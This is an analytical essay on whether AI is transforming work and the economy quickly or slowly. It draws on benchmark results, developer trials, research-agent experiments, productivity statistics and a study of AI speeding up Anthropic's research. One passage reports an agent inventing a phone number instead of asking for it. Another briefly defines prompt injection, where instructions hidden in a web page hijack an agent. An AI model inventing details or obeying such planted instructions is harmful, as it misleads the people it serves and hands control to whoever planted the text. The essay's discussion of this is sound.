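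The index should make people who expect rapid change cautious too. Analysts often measure AI progress by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. This works fairly well for coding, where longer tasks are usually harder for AI. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer. The agents still can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A forecast based on the length of coding tasks may therefore be a poor guide to other jobs.

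### Software engineering

Software engineering is probably where good test scores would first translate into useful work, because AI is especially good at coding and few regulations limit its use there. METR ran the best-known experiment on this in 2025, with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR chose at random whether the developers could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

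Those tools date from early 2025. METR repeated the experiment with newer ones and reported in February 2026 that returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Neither estimate ruled out no effect. But many developers kept tasks out of the trial that they were unwilling to do without AI, so METR thought the true time saving was probably larger.

Later in 2026, engineers described very large time savings on particular projects. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) recounts how one engineer supervising Claude translated the 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, by Engineer's Codex,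 reports that one engineer led most of that work with a team's support. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Rewriting existing software suits AI unusually well, because engineers already know what the new program has to do and can run it alongside the old one to see whether they match. This makes a rewrite like a huge benchmark task. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar project. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild most of the web framework Next.js for about $1,100. People who later analyzed the project found security weaknesses and doubted that the method would work as well for software without such good human-written tests.

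In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, note that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google released neither the prompt nor the code, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems on the web. Rabanser and colleagues still think the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

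In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that companies still need software engineers because AI has mostly compressed the coding part of the job, not the deciding and delivering that come before and after it. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

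Those two numbers are consistent if writing code was never most of the job. Suppose AI makes coding eight times as fast and everything else takes as long as before. If coding used to take a share *f* of the time, a project now takes 1 − *f* + *f*/8 of its former time. With 30% more releases, each one takes 1/1.3, or about 77%, of its former time, so *f* is about 26%. Lines of code are a crude measure, since AI may just write longer programs, but the estimate is plausible because older studies found that developers spent anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding.

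Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI won't remove the outer layers. Once AI can make a certain decision well, every company can delegate it, so making it well no longer gives any company an advantage, and people move on to harder decisions. Laws and professional norms can also require a person to answer for the product. The first argument assumes there will always be harder decisions that people make better than AI, which is part of what the two sides dispute. The accountability argument is stronger, but it concerns what society decides to allow, so no test of AI's abilities can settle it.

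The rewrites suggest that the outer layers could shrink even if AI's judgement doesn't improve, because a company that writes better specifications and tests can safely hand more of the work to agents. Writing these takes time, but AI can help.

### Narayanan's tests from 2025

In their April 2025 dialogue, Cotra and Narayanan discussed several results that would count against the speed limit argument. Cotra proposed most of them, and Narayanan accepted them.

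One test was whether skills that AI learns from games, code and simulations carry over to open-ended tasks. Narayanan added that the most convincing experiment would be to work mostly or entirely in a laboratory to develop a real-world ability, such as drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client.

AI has probably passed this test in part. The freelance projects include work as different as jewellery design and data analysis, and 230 of the 240 are private, which makes it hard for developers to train on them directly. But AI companies don't publish everything they train on. If Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 on thousands of similar projects, its score would come more from direct practice than from skills learned on other kinds of work. Cotra foresaw this difficulty, saying that people can't test whether skills carry over without knowing what is in the training data.

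AI has done less well at being reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even when the agent is allowed to be too slow and expensive to sell. The iPhone app is a reasonable comparison because the researchers gave the agent a generous budget and plenty of time. The agent invented a phone number when it could have asked for one, so it isn't reliable enough to plan a wedding. Opus 4.6 is several versions old, but newer models also seem to fall short. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54% in Anthropic's comparison.

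Cotra asked Narayanan whether his thinking would shift if, "in 2025 or 2026", there was a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He said it would be "a big shift". He also said he would significantly change his assessment if someone overcame all the main barriers within a year or two "even for one application". The barriers he listed included reliability, cost, trouble with context, and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in something an agent reads, such as a web page, hijack the agent.

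With less than a month left, the prediction about a general assistant looks unlikely to come true. The app experiment used OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents on a wide range of long tasks. Kapoor and colleagues needed about eight hours to set it up, so it did not work "out of the box", and they acknowledge that it has security risks. A failed prediction would be some evidence for Narayanan, though a sceptic could say that whether he wants to use an assistant is a poor measure of whether it works.

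Coding is the best candidate for the "one application". Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote in June 2026 that it had become the norm for engineers to use coding agents under supervision. But the supervision is exhausting, and in one sample of open-source developers, only 44% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' saved work. Engineers have found ways to use unreliable agents, which is a smaller achievement than Narayanan had in mind.

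### The joint forecasts for 2027 to 2029

The forecasts in the joint essay are harder to use as tests because both teams made them. The teams thought AI might match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every ability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Progress has been fast. Fable 5.2, for instance, scored 74% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in early 2025.

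In Asterisk, the teams also wrote that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029 as reliably as a human travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient flight but won't send you to London by accident. Almost no outcome could prove this forecast wrong, because someone who wouldn't be surprised by failure may not be surprised by success either. But the teams disagreed about how long such faults would last. The *AI 2027* team thought AI would probably overcome them within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. If agents can book travel dependably by 2030, that will favour the *AI 2027* team's view.

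Another of their forecasts already looks doubtful. Both teams expected AI to still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially longer to solve as it grows. Many results in computer science had assumed the hypothesis. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

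Whether these results count depends partly on what "independently" means. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a clearer case. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. People had still decided that the problem was worth solving, but a doctoral student who solves a problem suggested by a supervisor has made a discovery, and it would be odd to hold AI to a higher standard.

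It is less clear that these results count as "science", because none of them required an experiment. A realist could therefore limit the forecast to subjects such as biology. But the joint essay set no such limit, and adding one afterwards would make the forecast much harder to disprove. On a plain reading, both teams were wrong, because AI made such discoveries more than two years before the date they named.

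Because both teams signed the forecast, its failure is weak evidence about which of them to trust on other questions. It is more relevant to the gap between tests and work. In mathematics, AI produced original results that mathematicians care about soon after it scored high on benchmarks. But computers can check many proofs, so a mathematician's work resembles a benchmark more closely than an architect's or a manager's does.

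### Research without an automatic check

Many research questions have no such check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers, having spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a major conference.

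The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken, but dropped them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it.

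AI reviewers criticized the drafts over dozens of rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on in the same direction. An AI critic had improved the freelance projects, where the brief described what the client wanted, but here the agents had to work out for themselves what a better study would look like. Noticing an error and knowing what to do about it seem to be different skills, and AI would need both to become reliable by catching its own mistakes, as Cotra hopes.

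Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Anonymous review has serious faults too. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

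*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor's well-known views could have influenced the study. The researchers want opponents of those views on the core team next time, and they plan to test more papers and newer models, including Fable 5. Fable 5.2 completed about five times as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, so it would be risky to assume that the newest models would fail in the same way.

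## Whether AI is changing the economy quickly or slowly

An agent that can finish 99 of 240 freelance projects changes the economy only when businesses use it and reorganize their work around it. Realists expect that to take decades. Before most of the evidence was available, several economists described what fast or slow change would look like. Their tests are a better starting point than headlines from the latest quarter.

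The likelihood ratios below are rough judgements and use the same definitions of rapid and gradual change as before. A ratio above 1 favours rapid change.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked how anyone could tell that an economic singularity was coming, a point after which better computers make growth speed up year after year. He put the threshold at growth of 20% a year, the low end of what some authors require of transformative AI.

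Cheap computing isn't enough, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". Its effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses replace labour with capital as their relative prices change. Suppose computers become 10% cheaper relative to workers. With an elasticity of 1.25, businesses use about 12.5% more computing per worker, so capital takes a larger share of their spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 5% more, and capital's share shrinks however much computers improve.

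Capital's share matters because of how growth adds up:

growth of output = α × (growth of capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is capital's share of income. Suppose the workforce is constant, the capital stock grows by 3% a year and capital gets 10% better each year. Output then grows by 5.2% a year if α is 0.4, and by 10.4% if α is 0.8. A richer economy also invests more, so capital grows faster than 3% and growth keeps rising. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, though workers get a shrinking share of total income.

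Nordhaus derived six tests from this model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, has since updated them in *Tracking the economic singularity*, keeping three and adding others for a total of 12 indicators.

| Sign of a coming singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses can easily replace labour with capital | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to measure |
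| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Negative | Dropped: could point either way |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Positive, but over 100 years away | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Official figures miss large productivity gains | Negative | Dropped for now: no regular data |

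Nordhaus got his dates by extending recent trends in a straight line. In his model, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches 80%. That share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, which would take it to 80% in about 2100. But a straight line is an odd way to date an event defined by acceleration. One commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, also objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data. His tests could show that no singularity had begun by the mid-2010s, but they are much weaker evidence about whether one would begin in the 2030s.

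The Stanford lab's "strong evidence" is weaker than it sounds. The lab compares each indicator with the range expected if it had stayed near its 2010 level. A value in the top 20% of that range counts as mild evidence, and one in the top 5% counts as strong. In July 2026, two indicators were strong, four were mild and six were neutral. That put six of the 12 in the top 20%, compared with the two or three expected by chance if the indicators were independent. But both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continued old upward trends, which a realist would also expect.

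Growth in output, total factor productivity and output per hour would better distinguish the two views, but all three were neutral. Real interest rates may also be worth watching, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, which can push rates up. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now rates them as mild evidence of transformation, up from neutral in an earlier version of its page, though rates can rise for many other reasons. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation", and the 12 results together are about equally likely on either view.

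### Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66%

The best-known forecast of a small effect comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain to the whole economy equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average saving on each. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs alongside those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in 2024, and of Anton Korinek and colleagues, who modelled three scenarios for Anthropic in 2026.

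| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, "extreme" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of those where using AI will pay | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Saving where people use AI | 27% | 40% | 0.8 (on a log scale) |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 13.4% in six years |

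In Acemoglu's version, AI affects 4.6% of the economy (20% × 23%). Where businesses use it, they save 27% of labour costs, or about 14% of all costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted a figure of 0.71% from a first draft. Acemoglu thought even an estimate this low might be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have clear right answers.

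Later progress in AI affects the 23% assumption most, because it depends on what AI can do and how much it costs, and both have changed enormously since 2024. Raising it to 50% and changing nothing else more than doubles the forecast, to 1.4%. Also using Aghion and Bunel's figure of 60% for the share of tasks AI could affect raises the forecast to 4.3%. So the two forecasts differ tenfold mostly because they assume AI reaches different shares of the economy, and only slightly because they assume different savings there.

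Acemoglu's inputs are now out of date, but nobody has shown that his estimate of a 0.66% gain over ten years is wrong. That is less than 0.07% a year, far too small to see in national statistics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on total productivity still appeared small in mid-2026.

The formula also counts only savings on tasks people already do, so it leaves out new products and discoveries. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research, and cite the Navier–Stokes solution as an example. A realist can still expect modest gains over the next decade, but should no longer use the 0.66% figure as the reason.

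### The bet on the 2020s

Brynjolfsson has a bet with Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University who thinks recent inventions matter much less than trucks and aeroplanes did. The stake is $400, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), and Brynjolfsson calls the wager "more of a reputational bet". He wins if output per hour in US private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post by one of his co-authors, notes that this growth averaged 1.1% in the 2010s, by Gordon's count.

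Brynjolfsson is well ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, puts productivity growth at 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. Given that pace, he wins if growth averages at least about 0.8% over the remaining three and a quarter years. On Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, 14 forecasters give him a 66% chance, which looks too low unless they expect a deep recession or large revisions to the data.

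But we would learn little about AI if Brynjolfsson won. The threshold is below the 2.2% average since 1947, and Carollo and colleagues say the pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Daniel Rock, who also expects Brynjolfsson to win, attributes the recent gains to the machine learning of the 2010s.

CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom* suggests that productivity could have risen without new technology if companies kept too many staff through the pandemic and then let them go. This would explain why the amount of labour businesses use has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than it did from 2013 to 2019, while growth in output has barely changed. The bet's current standing is perhaps 1.1 times as likely if change will be rapid as if it will be slow.

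### Why early gains can hide

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Chad Syverson use what they call the productivity J-curve to explain why a major technology might at first seem to do nothing, or even to do harm. Companies have to redesign work and train people before they benefit from the technology. National statistics count the hours this takes but mostly don't count the improved organisation as output.

A hypothetical insurer has 100 employees who each handle ten claims a day, or 1,000 in total. It moves 20 of them to redesign the work around AI. With AI's help, the other 80 handle 12 claims each, or 960 in total. Output per employee has fallen by 4%, even though AI made each claims handler 20% more productive. When the 20 return to handling claims, the total rises to 1,200, and productivity appears to jump by 25%.

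In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the United States was leaving the dip and entering a "harvest phase". He estimated that productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, but said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend (Fortune, 2026). The evidence since then hasn't confirmed it. Output per hour grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and his lab's tracker showed no break in July.

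The J-curve makes ordinary productivity figures weak evidence for either side. Someone who ignored it might give ordinary growth in 2026 a 60% chance if change was going to be rapid and a 95% chance if it was going to be gradual, a ratio of 0.63. If investment in reorganisation may be masking companies' gains, the 60% should be more like 85%, which raises the ratio to about 0.9. Good figures also become harder to interpret, since a surge could come from software that companies installed years ago.

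This excuse expires, though. Anyone who expects a transformed economy by 2036 can't still be explaining flat productivity by hidden investment in 2033.

According to *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026), the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics. Nordhaus's sixth test partly answers this concern. Statisticians can easily miss the value of a free chatbot used at home. But if businesses use AI to make cars or process mortgages more cheaply, the gain should appear in the productivity of those industries, even if nobody measures the AI properly.

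### Who uses AI, and how much

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, and PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reported over a billion monthly users for Google's app. But trying a chatbot is easy, and realists expect the slow part of adoption to come later. Such wide use is perhaps 1.2 times as likely if change is going to be rapid as it is if change is going to be slow.

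Use at work is a better guide, though the figures depend on what surveys ask. An Economist article in The Nightly, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, cites an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said in the third quarter of 2026 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. So roughly two-thirds of those who used AI at work did not use it every day.

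Businesses are further behind. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

A business that uses AI may also get nothing measurable from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and around 80% reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years. Executives may not notice small gains, and competition can lead companies to pass gains on to customers instead of keeping them as profit. Still, if AI were going to transform the economy within ten years, you would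 expect the share of companies reporting an effect to be rising by now. Light use of AI is about 0.8 times as likely if the rapid view is right as if the slow view is, and the flat 37% is about 0.7 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios in full would overstate the evidence against the rapid view, because they overlap: a company that hardly uses AI has no profit from it to report.

### Building data centres and using AI

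The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. In November, Axios attributed this partly to consumer spending and partly to business investment in the AI build-out. This is fast for a rich country, but growth from building data centres is different from growth from using AI. Building a data centre adds to gross domestic product (GDP) whether or not its computers are later put to productive use.

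Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. The increase of about $380 billion would be a little over 1% of US GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion. It would add less than that to US growth, because the firms also build in other countries and import many of their chips. If their spending then stayed the same in 2027, they would build data centres as fast as before, but that spending would no longer contribute directly to growth.

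The spending does show how much investors expect. Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending, and calculate that the investment makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7 times. Companies with this much to lose have probably thought hard about demand, but so had the builders of the dot-com era. The spending is perhaps 1.2 times as likely if AI is changing the economy quickly as it is if the change is slow.

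Revenue is better evidence, since customers are paying for something they use. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed the superforecasters' year-end forecast about five months early. But in December, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier. Revenue that beats forecasts by this much is about 1.3 times as likely if change will be rapid as if it will be slow, and a longer stall would cancel out this evidence for rapid change.

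The price of a given amount of AI work is falling quickly, so revenue grows only if customers buy much more of it. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) treats whether demand grows faster than prices fall as the deciding question. If it does, AI takes up an ever larger share of the economy. Otherwise, it transforms a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and most of the money spent on data centres is lost. In late November, Quiggin found the second outcome a little more plausible, but added that no one can tell for sure.

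Output per hour comes closer to measuring the use of AI, but a single quarter is too noisy to rely on. On 5 November, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first official estimate of growth, an annual rate of 3.6%. A month later the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised it to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. The estimate for growth over the whole year rose much less, from 2.1% in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%, which is close to the average since 1947.

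Syverson, writing for the think tank EIG (2026), says a few case studies convincingly show AI raising productivity in particular businesses, but nobody yet knows whether it is doing so across the whole economy. A year of 2.4% productivity growth is about as likely whether AI is changing the economy quickly or slowly.

Labour's share of income has moved further from its historical range. In the third quarter, workers received 52.7% of the value of business output outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. A broader measure, in the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), puts pay and benefits at 49.6% of all domestic income. The fall is in the direction Nordhaus's third test predicts. On the first measure, capital receives the other 47.3%, and if that share rose by Nordhaus's 0.47 percentage points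 a year, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, in the late 2090s. The projected date has therefore hardly changed in the nearly ten years since he wrote. The record low is perhaps only 1.2 times as likely if AI is changing the economy quickly as it is if the change is slow, because the decline began long before AI could have caused it.

### Jobs and wages

The most discussed evidence of harm to workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It used records from a large payroll company and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same decline. A plausible reason is that AI is good at the textbook knowledge new graduates have and worse at what people learn on the job.

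In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They could rule out average effects from chatbots larger than 1% on either. The workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time.

Both results can be true. An average over workers of every age can hide a fall among the youngest, especially if companies respond by hiring fewer people rather than cutting pay. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, before coding agents were very useful. But AI may not account for all of the American decline, because interest rates had risen and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

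Carollo and colleagues reviewed this research in 2026 and concluded that effects on the labour market were "small and somewhat mixed". They saw some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and thought most of the transition still lay ahead. Brynjolfsson agrees about the economy as a whole, saying in August 2026 that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026).

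Hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7% more than prices in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.4%, so labour's share of income fell. Steady total employment is nearly certain on the gradual view and perhaps 85% likely on the rapid one, which makes it about 0.9 times as likely on the rapid view. The decline in employment among young workers is about 1.2 times as likely on the rapid view, and would be stronger evidence for that view if it spread to experienced workers.

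### Scientists with too many ideas

If AI made science much faster, the effects on growth could eventually be far larger than any in Acemoglu's formula. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) see suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention that helps people invent, and they expect it to raise productivity growth later.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

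Realists predicted this pattern for software engineering, where faster coding left the rest of the job as slow as before. The survey suggests that it also holds for some of AI's most enthusiastic users. But people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as METR's first experiment with developers showed, and a longer list of hypotheses could still help science if AI has improved the ones at the top. The growing backlogs are about 0.8 times as likely on the rapid view as on the slow one, because rapid change would require AI to speed up the testing too.

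### What would count strongly against gradual change

In August 2026, five people made a bet with a more dramatic test. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win. Measuring from the previous peak prevents a rebound from a recession from counting. Moll and Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000, so the bet makes financial sense for MacAskill's side only if they put the chance of such growth at 20% or more, and for Moll's side only if they put it at 20% or less.

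In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are exploding but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. One reason is that if AI made legal documents almost free, people would spend some of the money they saved on things AI can't fully produce, such as housing or a nurse's attention, and those would then limit growth. Nordhaus had found a weak tendency of this kind in American spending since 1929, with the goods whose prices fell fastest taking a slightly smaller share.

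Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline, and call even that "massive", since it would double the size of the economy in about 15 years. Such growth is hard to classify as either rapid or gradual. Growth of 4.7% a year would greatly surprise Gordon, but Moll would still win his bet.

Growth of 15% would settle the matter, but too late to help anyone prepare. Kling's *AI and the Economy* describes a test that would come sooner. The writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet that the economy would stay basically "normal" through February 2029, as judged by measures such as unemployment, GDP and wages. A realist who expects slow dislocation should be happy to take deBoer's side.

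One milestone is US GDP in 2030. Anthropic's scenarios put it 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% above a baseline of about $33.5 trillion in 2025 prices, according to *Anthropic Declares the Singularity Has Arrived* by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026). The top scenario would be hard to reconcile with gradual change. The 8.3% scenario would be ambiguous, as would growth of 4 to 5%.

Output per hour in US business outside farming could provide an earlier test that is easier to check. Suppose it grew by more than 4% in each of two consecutive years by the end of 2029, without a recession beforehand. This is nearly twice the average since 1947, and it would be hard to explain by companies shedding spare staff. Such growth might have a 35% chance if change is rapid and a 3% chance if it is gradual, making it about 12 times as likely under rapid change. Someone who gives rapid change a 30% chance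 should raise that to about 83% if the growth happened, and lower it only to 22% if it didn't, because rapid change could still start after 2029.

Company surveys could provide weaker evidence a year or two earlier. A rise in the share of companies reporting any effect on profit, from 37% to 70% by the end of 2028, might be three times as likely if AI is changing the economy quickly as it would be if the change is slow.

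People who expect rapid change should also accept a deadline. The chance that annual productivity growth stays at or below 3% through the end of 2030 might be 25% if the rapid view is right and 70% if the gradual view is right. If that happens, someone who gave the rapid view a 30% chance should lower it to about 13%, and by then the J-curve would be a poor explanation for the lack of faster growth.

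## Whether AI that speeds up AI research would end the gradual pattern

Productivity figures and company surveys can only measure changes that have reached the wider economy. If AI companies used their best systems mainly to build better AI, the effects in the rest of the economy could stay small for years and then arrive within a short period. A realist who waited to see those effects before changing their mind would be too late to prepare for them.

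### Cotra's argument about delayed effects

Cotra put this challenge to Narayanan in their 2025 debate. They discussed the worry that AI's effects will be "really back-loaded" because companies apply it almost exclusively to research on more powerful AI. The companies would still sell products, but would put in only enough effort to keep investors interested. Cotra saw a good chance that this process would take only a few years, leaving governments too little time to respond.

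If AI sped up AI research, a laboratory's AI might improve within a year from a mediocre office assistant to one that can learn any office job in a day. Insurers and hospitals would use the mediocre version throughout that year, so national statistics would look ordinary until the end of it. If this is plausible, the ordinary productivity growth of 2026 is even weaker evidence for gradual change.

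OpenAI's priorities partly fit the description. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) opens with a post reporting that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that using AI to do AI research was by far the company's top priority, ahead of making models that sell. But OpenAI and Anthropic earn large revenues from their products, so they have hardly kept AI to themselves. Narayanan told Cotra that AI companies had ended up doing much more product work than they had hoped to.

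He answered her argument with the speed limit argument that a company can't build a broadly capable AI in private if AI has to learn through deployment. He also predicted that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies".

The first answer works less well for AI research than for travel booking, because an AI company's agents can learn AI research by doing its own work. The company's staff will put up with the agents' mistakes, and the company owns the records of what went wrong. The agents would still know little about running a hospital, unless the research produced an AI that could learn from very few examples.

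Cotra replies to the second answer that the first explosive consequences matter more than the last job AI takes over. Cautious hospitals and courts may keep AI out of that last job for decades, but regulation and customers' preferences don't slow down criminals in the same way. Very capable AI could therefore do serious harm while most of the economy still looked normal. The realist account of slow adoption is mostly about useful applications, so it doesn't address this objection.

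### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, which studied Anthropic without payment from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

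It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the scores, and fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. METR suggests it may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

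METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

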